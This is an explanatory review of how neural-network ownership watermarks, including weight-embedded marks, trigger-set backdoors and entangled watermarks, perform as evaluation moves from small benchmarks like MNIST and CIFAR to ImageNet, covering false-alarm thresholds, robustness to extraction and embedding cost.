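# Scalability of model watermarking from small benchmarks such as MNIST to large real-world datasets

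## What is a model watermark, and what does it mean for one to scale?

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a trained neural network puts into the network to recognise copies of it later. The mark is either in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in its behaviour on a few secret inputs. Marks in the text or images a model produces are a separate subject.

Owners watermark models because they are expensive to train and easy to copy. Training takes labelled data, specialist knowledge and computing time. According to *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), training a very deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took several weeks on the best graphics processors of the day. The finished network is a file that can be copied. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues,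 2018) considers a seller who may worry that a customer will share this file in breach of the licence or resell it. Someone without the file can still copy the model by sending it many inputs and training a new model, called an extracted model, on the answers. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it gives the owner a way to recognise a copy afterwards and press a claim.

It is less clear whether watermarks still work on large models and large datasets. Boenisch (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, called scalability an open question because researchers had mostly tested their schemes on small research datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Boenisch called for new tests on larger real-world data to check properties including training efficiency, trigger set size and integrity.

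### Marks in the weights

Uchida and colleagues wrote their mark into the weights as a string of bits, which the owner reads with a secret key. The owner picks one convolutional layer of the network (a layer that slides small filters across the image) and averages its weights over all the filters, because the order of the filters is arbitrary. This leaves a list of numbers, $w$. The key is a matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each number in $w$ by the matching number in row $j$ and adds up the products:

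$b_j = 1$ if $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0$, and $b_j = 0$ otherwise.

Any network gives some string of bits when read this way. To get the owner's string, Uchida and colleagues added a term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$

Here $E_0$ is the loss on the original task, $E_R$ is a penalty that grows when the sums have the wrong sign, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the task loss (0.01 in their experiments). Large networks have more weights than they need, so training can usually find values that keep both terms low.

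Their main test put a 256-bit mark into a layer with 576 averaged weights, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The key recovered every bit, and the network misclassified 7.97% of the test images, against 8.04% for the same network without a mark, a gap small enough to be noise. Adding the mark during training worked better than directly altering the weights of a finished network. When they tried the latter, the mildest setting that got every bit right raised the error to 10.57%. A layer also has limited room for a mark, and error or embedding loss rose when there were more bits than averaged weights, as with 2,048 bits in a layer that had 1,152.

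The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read such a mark. Researchers call this white-box verification. A thief can run the copy on a server and sell its answers without revealing the weights.

### Marks in the behaviour

The other family of watermarks can be verified from the model's answers alone, which is called black-box verification. The owner prepares a trigger set, a small collection of secret inputs with chosen and usually wrong labels, and trains the model to give those labels. An independently trained model is unlikely to give the same labels. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor, and normally worry about an attacker planting one. Adi and colleagues use a backdoor as the owner's watermark, in four steps.

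1. The owner collects 100 abstract images and gives each one a class at random. One abstract picture in their set became an "automobile". Since the pairs have nothing to do with one another, an outsider who learns some of them learns nothing about the rest.
2. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each image and each label. This is a string that hides its contents and that the owner can later open in only one way. A dated public record of these strings shows that the owner did not invent the triggers after seeing the suspect model.
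3. Training goes through the data in batches, and the owner adds two trigger images to every batch. The model learns them like any other labelled example. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 100, one pass through the 50,000 training images makes 500 batches, so each trigger comes up about ten times per pass.
4. To check a suspect, the owner sends it the 100 triggers and counts how often it answers with the chosen label. That share is the watermark success rate. The owner claims the model as a copy if the rate exceeds a decision threshold fixed beforehand.

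Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two worked best. They guessed that extra triggers slow training because of batch normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each batch by its own average and spread.

On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the marked model again matched every trigger and the unmarked model matched one. Accuracy was 73.67% with the mark and 74.01% without. The unmarked models matched about as many triggers as random guessing would, which is one in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in a hundred on CIFAR-100. Adi and colleagues also ran the scheme on ImageNet, where the marked model again matched every trigger.

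These figures come from models trained on the triggers from the start. A watermark can also be added to a finished model by training it further with the triggers mixed in. This gave the same success rate and almost the same accuracy, but the watermark was never more durable under later fine-tuning than one learned from the start, and was sometimes much less durable.

### What a watermark has to do

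Uchida and colleagues adapted the first list of requirements for model watermarks from image watermarking. It consisted of fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency, and did not address false alarms. Later lists added integrity, which does, including Boenisch's and the one in *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of eleven schemes.

Fidelity is how well the marked model keeps its accuracy on its original task. Researchers measure it by training the model with and without the mark and comparing the test accuracies. In Adi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the marked model's accuracy was 0.34 percentage points lower. Efficiency is how much extra computation the owner needs to embed and verify the mark. Boenisch found that most studies did not explicitly evaluate this computation.

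Integrity means that the watermark test rarely raises false alarms on unmarked models. It is hard to measure because in principle it covers every other model, and a researcher can train only a few dozen. Robustness means that the mark survives when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data), compresses it or trains a copy on its answers.

Raising the decision threshold reduces false alarms but misses more copies. Of the CIFAR-10 models, the unmarked one had a success rate of 7% and the marked one 100%. When Adi and colleagues trained the marked model further on STL-10, another set of labelled photographs, its success rate dropped to 72%, measured with its original output layer. An owner using a threshold of 90% would miss this third model, although it is a copy. A threshold of 5% would catch it, but the owner would also wrongly accuse the maker of the unmarked model. Any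 threshold from 10% to 70% classifies all three models correctly.

Three models are too few to set a threshold. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers proposing the schemes gave no method for setting one, so they devised their own. For CIFAR-10, they trained 30 unmarked models, tested each against 100 randomly generated keys of 100 triggers, and fitted a normal curve to the number of matches. This put the threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme at about 15%, which an unmarked model should exceed one time in twenty.

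### The benchmark datasets

Four image collections recur in this research. MNIST consists of scanned digits handwritten by census employees and high-school students, centred and scaled to the same size. LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommended it in *THE MNIST DATABASE* to people who want to try learning methods without much data preparation. The two CIFAR sets contain small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes for CIFAR-10, such as "frog" and "truck", and a hundred finer ones for CIFAR-100.

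The name ImageNet can refer to a full image collection or to a subset of it. The full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Adi and colleagues and Lukas and colleagues used the subset chosen for the yearly ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. Its photographs come from the web and vary in size, averaging 472 by 405 pixels according to *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022). Researchers resize them to a common size before training. A typical recipe, in *Matrix and tensor decompositions for training binary neural networks* (2019), resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then crops a random 224 by 224 square.

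| Dataset | Training images | Other images | Classes | Training images per class | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 test | 10 | about 6,000 | 28 × 28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 test | 10 | 5,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 test | 100 | 500 | 32 × 32, colour |
| ImageNet (competition subset, 2012–14) | 1,281,167 | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224, colour |

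ImageNet has 21 times as many training images as MNIST, and each cropped image contains 192 times as many values. An MNIST digit has 784 values, one per pixel, while a cropped ImageNet photograph has 150,528, with three colour values per pixel.

### What grows when a dataset grows

A watermark that works on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet has withstood several changes at once. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes ImageNet as similar to CIFAR-10 but on a much bigger scale, with full-resolution pictures and a hundred times as many classes. Its photographs often show several objects, so even a person would struggle to label them all correctly. Networks trained on ImageNet are also usually bigger and take longer to train. "Scalability" can refer to any of these changes, or to the number of models the owner has to mark and check, and a scheme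 may handle one of them but fail on another.

More training examples make each pass through the data longer and make a trigger set of fixed size a smaller share of the training data. More classes make an unmarked model less likely to give the chosen label by chance, as the fall from 7% on CIFAR-10 to 1% on CIFAR-100 illustrates. The two datasets have the same number of images and the same image size, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the number of classes. But CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many examples of each class, and the unmarked model's accuracy was 19 points lower on it, so the task also got harder.

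Resolution can change while everything else stays the same. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), a network trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels went from 77.0% to 78.4% accuracy when tested at a higher resolution, with no further training. Trigger images are resized like all other inputs, so such a change could also raise or lower the watermark success rate.

Studies differ most in how they handle model size. Adi and colleagues used the same 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so their comparison tests the effect of the data but not of a larger network. They still had to limit computation by training for 30 passes through ImageNet, compared with 60 through the CIFAR sets. Lukas and colleagues changed the network along with the dataset, from a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the time to train an unmarked model rose from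 one hour to 100 hours on a single processor. If a watermark does worse in the second setting, those two results can't show whether the images, the classes or the network caused the drop. A larger layer may even help when the watermark is in the weights. In the network of Uchida and colleagues, the last group of layers had four times as many averaged weights as the first, and it took a 2,048-bit mark with no visible loss of accuracy.

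Scaling can also mean handling more models while the dataset stays the same. Boenisch used "scalability" in this sense too, for schemes that must serve many users because every customer's copy gets its own mark. An owner who checks many suspects will also face more false alarms. If one in twenty unmarked models exceeds the detection threshold, an owner who tests 1,000 unrelated models should expect about 50. Proving a claim in public also reveals the triggers, so whoever holds the copy can train the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggested preparing several trigger sets and releasing one for each proof, but adding too many sets reduces the model's accuracy.

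## Why does success on MNIST leave scalability open?

In one paragraph near the end of the review, Boenisch argued that nobody knows whether existing watermarking schemes scale, because they are "mainly applied and evaluated on rather small research datasets, like MNIST". Boenisch called for tests on larger real-world data and warned that a scheme that needs up to twice the training data may not suit every owner.

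Boenisch argued from missing evidence and did not predict that watermarks would fail on large datasets. Boenisch also assumed, without saying so, that results on small datasets don't automatically carry over to large ones. If a watermark behaved the same way on every dataset, a test on MNIST would be enough.

### The datasets researchers used

Boenisch's tables list 18 methods, and a few of them give a fair idea of how researchers tested. Uchida and colleagues, who proposed the first explicit watermark for neural networks, used CIFAR-10. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that their network was a wide residual network. Residual networks, or ResNets, have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) used only MNIST. *DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani,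 Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and described its tests as a proof of concept. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) used the widest range of data, including Fashion MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing, and Speech Commands, which contains recordings of ten spoken words.

| Scheme | Datasets | Networks |
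|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | wide ResNet |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | MNIST | three small networks, with 0.2 to 0.7 million weights |
| Darvish Rouhani and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | fully connected, convolutional, wide ResNet |
| Adi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
| Jia and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Speech Commands | small convolutional, ResNet-18, recurrent |

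Boenisch is right to say "mainly" rather than "only", because Adi and colleagues had used ImageNet in 2018, three years before the review, to show that their method worked on large-scale data. MNIST is also less universal than the review's wording might suggest, since two of the five schemes did not use it.

The ImageNet test still leaves Boenisch's question mostly open. Adi and colleagues reported the model's accuracy, its answers to the triggers and how well the watermark survived further training. They did not report how much computation the watermark added or vary the size of the trigger set, and they compared the marked model with only one unmarked model. These gaps concern training efficiency, trigger set size and integrity, the three properties Boenisch named.

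### Settings that depend on the data

Results on small datasets may not carry over to larger ones, partly because researchers choose a watermarking scheme's settings using the data they have.

The method of Le Merrer and colleagues shows how this can affect false alarms. They altered MNIST digits slightly, so that each lay close to the border between two classes and half of them fooled the network. They then trained the network further until it labelled all the altered digits correctly, and used these digits with their correct labels as the trigger set. An unmarked network should get many of them wrong because they are so close to a border. Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that it would match each label with a probability of one half. On that assumption, an owner with 100 triggers who claims any model that misses fewer than 42 of them will wrongly accuse an unmarked model less than one time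 in twenty.

Le Merrer and colleagues checked the assumption on three kinds of unmarked networks. When the alterations were weak (a strength of 0.025 or 0.1), some unmarked networks passed the test and would have raised a false alarm. At a strength of 0.5, none did. They concluded that the owner must choose a high strength and that the right value depends on the dataset. Their result therefore doesn't give an owner a setting to use on photographs.

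In the scheme of Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, the number of classes enters the mathematics directly. They mark a layer's activations, which are the numbers it produces for a given input. Each class has a centre, the average position of its activations, and the owner's bits go into the positions of some of these centres. To keep the classes in tidy clusters, they add this term to the loss:

$\lambda_1 \left( \lVert \mu_{y} - f(x) \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \neq y} \lVert \mu_i - f(x) \rVert^2 \right)$

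Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for input $x$, $\mu_y$ is the centre of the correct class and the other $\mu_i$ are the remaining centres. Training pulls each example towards its own centre and pushes it away from all the others. There are nine others with ten classes, and there would be 999 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 in all their experiments. Both of their datasets have ten classes, so their results don't show whether that value would suit a thousand.

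### Practice since the review

Researchers have since moved to more varied images, though not to much larger datasets. In *ComMark*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a trigger-set watermark whose triggers are ordinary images with some fine detail removed, much as JPEG compression does. They tested it on GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VGGFace (faces), using networks of 18 and 34 layers and averaging the results over five runs. They also extended it to other data, including speech and video.

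Traffic signs and faces are closer to commercial uses than handwritten digits are, but the face task seems to have been modest in size. The unmarked model gave the owner's label to 0.96% of the triggers on VGGFace and 1.03% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the face task, like CIFAR-100, had about a hundred classes.

Yang and colleagues also retested six earlier methods on the same four datasets. These included Adi and colleagues' method, which uses abstract images, and a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues that writes a word such as "TEST" on ordinary images. Before any attempt to remove the watermarks, every method had a success rate of at least 94.8% on every dataset, so embedding a trigger set in a model was not difficult across this range of sizes. The methods differed much more in whether the watermark carried over to extracted models.

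Standards have changed less. The standards body MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) published *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*, a specification with a 2026 copyright date. For image classification, it prescribes CIFAR-10 and two networks, VGG16 and the eight-layer ResNet8. Adi and colleagues had used a deeper ResNet on the same dataset eight years earlier.

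For tasks other than classification, the specification also includes Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and Div2K, a set of images for testing methods that increase resolution. Of the three methods that MPAI evaluated, only the one that records or alters weights at secret positions has results on these datasets. All the results for the two older methods, the weight-based watermark of Uchida and colleagues and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, come from CIFAR-10.

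MPAI scores a watermark on imperceptibility (its term for fidelity), robustness and computational cost. It does not measure how often unmarked models pass the test, so a scheme with many false alarms could still do well on all three scores. Boenisch had asked researchers to re-test this property, called integrity, among other properties. For trigger sets, MPAI counts the watermark as present if the model matches more than 40% of the triggers. This cut-off is probably safe on CIFAR-10, where Lukas and colleagues put the threshold for the same scheme at about 15%.

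### The entangled watermark

Jia and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether results carry over from one dataset to another, because they used one method on several datasets and reported the results side by side. They wanted a watermark that would transfer to extracted models.

An ordinary trigger set often fails to carry over to a copy of the model, because the copy learns from the model's outputs on ordinary inputs, which need not contain any trace of the triggers. Jia and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny network that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if their sum is more than 1. Its watermark is an extra rule that the output is 1 whenever $x_2$ is −1. A copy trained on ordinary inputs learned to output 1 when $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2$ is more than 1, which is almost the original rule. But the copy treats a negative $x_2$ as zero, so when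 $x_2$ is −1, its sum never exceeds 0.96. It therefore always outputs 0 on the triggers, and the watermark is lost.

They saw a similar division in a small network trained on MNIST, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Images with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. The network had in effect learned to classify digits and to recognize the watermark as separate tasks, so a copy could learn the first without the second.

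Their remedy is to make the network use the same neurons for both. To make triggers, the owner adds a small pattern to examples of one class and labels them as another class, the target. A "3" with a white square might get the label "5". The triggers can also come from a different dataset. The owner then trains the network to represent the triggers and real examples of the target class in the same way. A copy that learns to recognise real 5s should then learn the triggers as well.

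To measure how well two groups are mixed, Jia and colleagues used an existing formula, the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / T}}$

Here $x_i$ is a layer's representation of example $i$, and $y_i$ indicates whether the example is a trigger or a real member of the target class. Each exponential falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two points grows, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly it falls. The denominator sums these exponentials over all other examples, and the numerator sums them only over the others in example $i$'s group. If the groups form separate clusters, almost all of an example's near neighbours are in its own group, so the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size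 are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

Researchers usually want separate clusters, but here the owner wants the groups to mix. The formula therefore enters the total loss with a minus sign:

$L = L_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}_l$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, the sum runs over the layers $l$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight given to mixing. Since training lowers $L$, it raises the SNNL. The owner alternates between a few batches of ordinary data with $\kappa$ at zero and one batch of triggers and target-class examples with $\kappa$ above zero. On Fashion MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark if there were more than three ordinary batches per trigger batch, and accuracy fell sharply if there was less than one. With the triggers added, the model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data, which is why Boenisch worries about doubling.

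### Results by dataset

To test the watermark, Jia and colleagues had the marked model label its own training data and then trained a new network on those labels. They compared their method with ordinary training on triggers. The table gives the watermark success rate minus the rate for an unmarked model, with the reported spreads.

| Dataset | Network | Entangled, marked model | Entangled, extracted model | Ordinary triggers, extracted model |
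|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional | 99.9% (± 0.1) | 65.7% (± 10.9) | 0.3% (± 0.2) |
| Fashion MNIST | small convolutional | 87.8% (± 5.9) | 58.1% (± 13.0) | 9.0% (± 8.3) |
| Fashion MNIST | ResNet-18 | 94.2% (± 5.5) | 24.6% (± 18.0) | 5.7% (± 11.8) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 25.7% (± 8.7) | 18.7% (± 12.3) | 7.8% (± 14.2) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 67.9% (± 11.0) | 21.6% (± 9.8) | 8.3% (± 15.1) |
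| Speech Commands | recurrent | 96.5% (± 2.2) | 41.7% (± 22.4) | 3.6% (± 1.9) |

The entangled watermark had a higher average success rate than ordinary triggers on every extracted model, but its success rate fell from 65.7% on MNIST to about 20% on the two CIFAR datasets. Someone who had seen only the MNIST result would have greatly overestimated how well the watermark works on CIFAR.

A watermark success rate of 20% can still be useful. Jia and colleagues calculated that the average rate of 18.7% on CIFAR-10 is enough to claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. But the rate has a spread of 12.3 points across copies, so some would have a much weaker watermark and need many more queries.

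The CIFAR-10 result also has a different cause from the others, mostly a problem with embedding the watermark. The success rate was only 25.7% in the marked model, before any extraction. The extracted model kept nearly three quarters of that, compared with about two thirds on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the marked model reached 67.9%, and extraction removed about two thirds of that.

### Was it the dataset or the network?

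Jia and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and ResNet-18 for both CIFAR sets, so the fall from MNIST to CIFAR may reflect the change of network as well as the harder images.

They used both networks on only one dataset, Fashion MNIST, so the images and number of classes were the same in this comparison. The success rate in extracted models was 58.1% with the small network and 24.6% with the ResNet. Both results are noisy, but the gap of 33.5 points is larger than the spread of either.

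This makes it possible to break the 47-point fall from MNIST to CIFAR-10 into three steps:

- from MNIST to Fashion MNIST, with the small network: 7.6 points
- from the small network to ResNet-18, on Fashion MNIST: 33.5 points
- from Fashion MNIST to CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18: 5.9 points

By this estimate, the change of network accounts for about 70% of the fall, and the two changes of dataset account for the rest. The split is rough because it assumes that the effects of network and dataset add up. The two dataset steps are also smaller than the spreads, so they could be chance. The type of trigger may also have changed with the network. For the ResNets, Jia and colleagues took triggers from a different dataset, because forcing the usual ones to mix with real examples did more harm to accuracy. Even so, much of what looks like a dataset effect may come from the architecture.

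Jia and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to its shortcuts, which pass the input on largely unchanged. A "1" with a white square shares almost no features with a real "9", so a network has to transform both heavily before they look alike, and the shortcuts keep them apart. If the owner raises $\kappa$ to force them together, the network starts to confuse the real classes. On Fashion MNIST, they found that convolutional networks without shortcuts could still mix the two groups when given more layers, while comparable ResNets could not, so depth alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Switching from ordinary to entangled triggers also lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the small network.

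Using only MNIST, Le Merrer and colleagues found that a network's architecture strongly affected whether its watermark survived compression. When they compressed watermarked networks by half, both convolutional and recurrent networks kept an accuracy above 98%, but the watermark remained detectable in all of the convolutional networks and none of the recurrent ones.

An owner with a large ResNet has a weak watermark whether the network or the images are the main cause, but the cause matters for research. If ResNets are the main cause, researchers can detect the problem with little compute by running a large network on small images, and they might fix it with a different trigger design. If the images are the main cause, researchers need to test on large images.

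### The number of classes

Jia and colleagues found that watermarks are sensitive to the number of classes, especially their own entangled watermark. As they increased the number of classes towards the full CIFAR-100, models with either an entangled watermark or one made with ordinary triggers became significantly less accurate than an unmarked model. Their main results do not show this loss because they compare the two kinds of watermark with each other. On CIFAR-100, they report an accuracy of 53.9% with the entangled watermark and 54.1% with the ordinary one.

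They suspect that more classes crowd a network's internal space, since each class forms its own cluster, and that this makes it harder to bring two chosen clusters together. The success rates in extracted models don't settle this guess, because the rate for CIFAR-100 was only slightly higher than for CIFAR-10, a difference well within the spreads. A year before Boenisch's review, Jia and colleagues described scaling to complex tasks without a great loss of accuracy as an open problem.

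More classes also make the method harder to tune. The owner has to choose a source class and a target class, and the choice affects how well the watermark survives. On Fashion MNIST, pairs of similar classes worked better, but on Speech Commands there was no clear pattern. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, and Jia and colleagues trained and extracted a model for every one of them on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and Speech Commands. With 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet there are 999,000, so an owner could try only a tiny fraction of them. Having more pairs also helps the owner, because someone who wants to remove the watermark by guessing the pair has just as many to try.

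### Why small benchmarks persist

The most obvious reason is that training on large datasets takes a lot of compute. Adi and colleagues cut their ImageNet training short because it took so much. Jia and colleagues chose Fashion MNIST partly because it is harder than MNIST but takes about the same compute to train on, which let them explore many settings.

Computing time matters most when an experiment requires many models. Training is partly random, so one marked model is weak evidence about the next. Le Merrer and colleagues averaged over 30 separate markings for each of their three networks. Lukas and colleagues used 30 unmarked models to measure false alarms on CIFAR-10. Doing the same on ImageNet would take 125 days on a single processor, at their 100 hours per model.

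Without repeated runs, it is easy to mistake noise for a result. MPAI measured how much Adi and colleagues' watermark changed the classification error of VGG16 at five values of one setting, from 1 to 100. The relative changes were 22%, 12%, 7%, 28% and 12%, which follow no trend. Differences between training runs could explain them, but MPAI doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so this can't be checked.

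Researchers also use the same small datasets to compare their results with earlier ones, but a shared dataset doesn't make two numbers comparable if the triggers, the training and the copying all differ. Adi and colleagues' scheme had a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and Yang and colleagues got the same figure when they repeated it. Jia and colleagues also used ordinary training on triggers as their baseline, with the same dataset and type of network, but reached only 19.9% after subtracting the unmarked rate. Their triggers and training were different. Results for extracted models vary even within one study. When Yang and colleagues copied the same CIFAR-10 model in six ways, between 11% and 74% of Adi and colleagues' triggers still worked. Most of these copies also classified fewer than half of ordinary images correctly.

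Researchers can still use small benchmarks to show that a mechanism works at all, as Le Merrer and colleagues did for a watermark that an owner can check remotely. Small benchmarks can also expose a serious weakness with little computation. On MNIST, the success rate of ordinary triggers fell from nearly 100% in the marked model to 0.3% in the extracted one, which justifies looking for a better method before testing on ImageNet. They also allow researchers to change one thing at a time. The Fashion MNIST comparison did this with grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and it points to the network as a major cause of the weaker watermark.

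Such tests can cover large networks but not everything that changes with the data. Researchers have to train on data with a thousand classes or full-resolution images to find out what happens under those conditions.

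## How much training does a watermark add as the dataset grows?

Training on ImageNet takes far longer than training on CIFAR-10, but the extra training time for a watermark need not grow in proportion. It depends largely on when the owner embeds the watermark. Mixing triggers into every batch from the start lengthens the whole run by a percentage, so the extra time grows with the dataset. If the owner adds the watermark to a finished model instead, training can stop as soon as the model has learned it, which may take only a fraction of one pass through the data. The owner can also leave the model unchanged and attach a small separate network that recognises the triggers.

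### Training with the watermark from the start

Adi and colleagues append two trigger images to every batch. For a batch of $B$ ordinary images, this increases the number of images to process by a fraction $2/B$, which is 2% for the batches of 100 they used on the CIFAR sets and 0.8% for the batches of 256 they used on ImageNet. The increase does not depend on the size of the dataset. It was smaller on ImageNet only because the batches were bigger.

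The number of extra images grows with the dataset. One pass through ImageNet takes about 5,000 batches, which adds about 10,000 trigger images at two per batch. Over 30 passes, each of the 100 triggers appears about 3,000 times, compared with 600 times over 60 passes through CIFAR-10. A model probably doesn't need five times as many repetitions to learn the same pictures, so an owner could perhaps leave the triggers out of most batches. Adi and colleagues tested more than two triggers per batch but not fewer.

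The entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues trains the network to represent triggers and ordinary examples alike. It adds much more training because it uses whole batches of triggers. One trigger batch after every $r$ ordinary batches adds $1/r$ to the training, which is 50% for $r = 2$ and 100% for $r = 1$. This fits their estimate that the model trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data. It would add 50 to 100 hours to the 100-hour ImageNet run of Lukas and colleagues.

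Jia and colleagues based their time estimate on the amount of data and wrote that larger datasets needed a more detailed analysis. The true time could be longer, because the mixing term in their loss compares every pair of examples in a trigger batch. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and the original method compares them at several layers. On ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues did not have enough memory to compare pairs at every layer, so they used only one. That may not matter much, since Jia and colleagues had noticed that the last layers seemed to be enough.

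### Adding the watermark to a finished model

Lukas and colleagues timed many schemes under the same conditions. They put eleven of them into one software toolbox, ran each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured all times on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor. The schemes fall into four groups:

- Four use triggers chosen without reference to the model. These are the abstract images of Adi and colleagues and three kinds of trigger from Zhang and colleagues: images with a stamped pattern, images with added noise, and images from an unrelated dataset.
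- Three use triggers that depend on the model, including the entangled watermark and the borderline digits of Le Merrer and colleagues.
- Three write the mark into the weights or activations, including the schemes of Uchida and colleagues and Darvish Rouhani and colleagues.
- One, called DAWN, leaves the model as it is and deliberately gives wrong answers to a small share of queries.

For every scheme except DAWN, Lukas and colleagues took a trained model and trained it further with the watermark. For several schemes they used early stopping, ending training once the watermark loss no longer improved. With the abstract images on ImageNet, they checked the loss every 200 batches and stopped after five checks without progress, so training can end after little more than 1,000 batches. At 256 images per batch, that is about a fifth of one pass through ImageNet.

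On CIFAR-10, where an unmarked model took an hour to train, watermarks with triggers chosen without reference to the model took the longest to embed, at about 20% of the training time, or 12 minutes. Watermarks in the weights took about 9%, or five minutes. On ImageNet, where training took 100 hours, the entangled watermark took the longest, at just over 1.6% of the training time, or a little more than an hour and a half. The longest embedding time rose about eightfold while the training time rose a hundredfold. Lukas and colleagues concluded that all the schemes were efficient.

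The share fell because the model has only about 100 triggers to learn on either dataset, and it can learn them without seeing all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs again. But the eightfold rise comes from comparing two different schemes. The entangled watermark took considerably longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while the simpler trigger sets were relatively quick on ImageNet.

The stopping rule may also have exaggerated the fall. For the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, Lukas and colleagues checked the loss after every 200 batches on ImageNet but only after each full pass on CIFAR-10, where training could stop only after five passes without improvement. If a full training run took 60 passes, as it did for Adi and colleagues, those five would make up 8% of it, nearly all of the 9% that Lukas and colleagues measured for marks in the weights. More frequent checks might have greatly reduced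 the amount of training measured for embedding on CIFAR-10.

### Why the entangled watermark looks both costly and cheap

For the same ImageNet run, watermarking would add 50 to 100 hours based on Jia and colleagues' estimate, while Lukas and colleagues measured less than two. The figures differ mainly because Jia and colleagues trained their models from scratch and inserted trigger batches throughout training. Lukas and colleagues started with an already trained model, and the watermark stabilized after the model had seen about 100,000 images, or 8% of one pass through ImageNet.

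They also used fewer trigger batches. On ImageNet, about one batch in ten contained triggers, compared with the one in four that Jia and colleagues needed on Fashion MNIST. Even with fewer triggers, the watermark survived one common kind of extraction on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although another kind removed it on both.

The table compares the two approaches using the training times of Lukas and colleagues. The times for adding watermarks to finished models were measured, while the times for embedding them from the start are estimated from the number of images, assuming that a trigger takes as long to process as any other image.

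| Watermark | Embedded | Extra time on CIFAR-10 (1-hour run) | Extra time on ImageNet (100-hour run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set, two per batch | from the start | about 1 minute | about 47 minutes |
| Entangled | from the start | 30 to 60 minutes | 50 to 100 hours |
| Trigger set | in a finished model | about 12 minutes | at most 1.6 hours |
| Entangled | in a finished model | at most 12 minutes | just over 1.6 hours |
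| In the weights | in a finished model | about 5 minutes | at most 1.6 hours |

Waiting until the model is trained to add a simple trigger set may save no time. Adding the watermark later does save time with the entangled method, and with any model the owner has already trained, because starting again would take another 100 hours.

### Whether a later watermark lasts as long

A watermark that takes little training to add is of little use if it disappears easily. In tests by Adi and colleagues, watermarks added late were sometimes much less durable than those added early.

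They also compared the two within a single network. They took a model that had learned one trigger set from the start and taught it a second set of 100 images. When they then trained the model further, its success rate on the second set dropped significantly, while the first set remained embedded. A shorter embedding time can't explain the difference, because both sets had the same number of passes. Early stopping gives a late watermark less training, which could weaken it further, but they did not test that.

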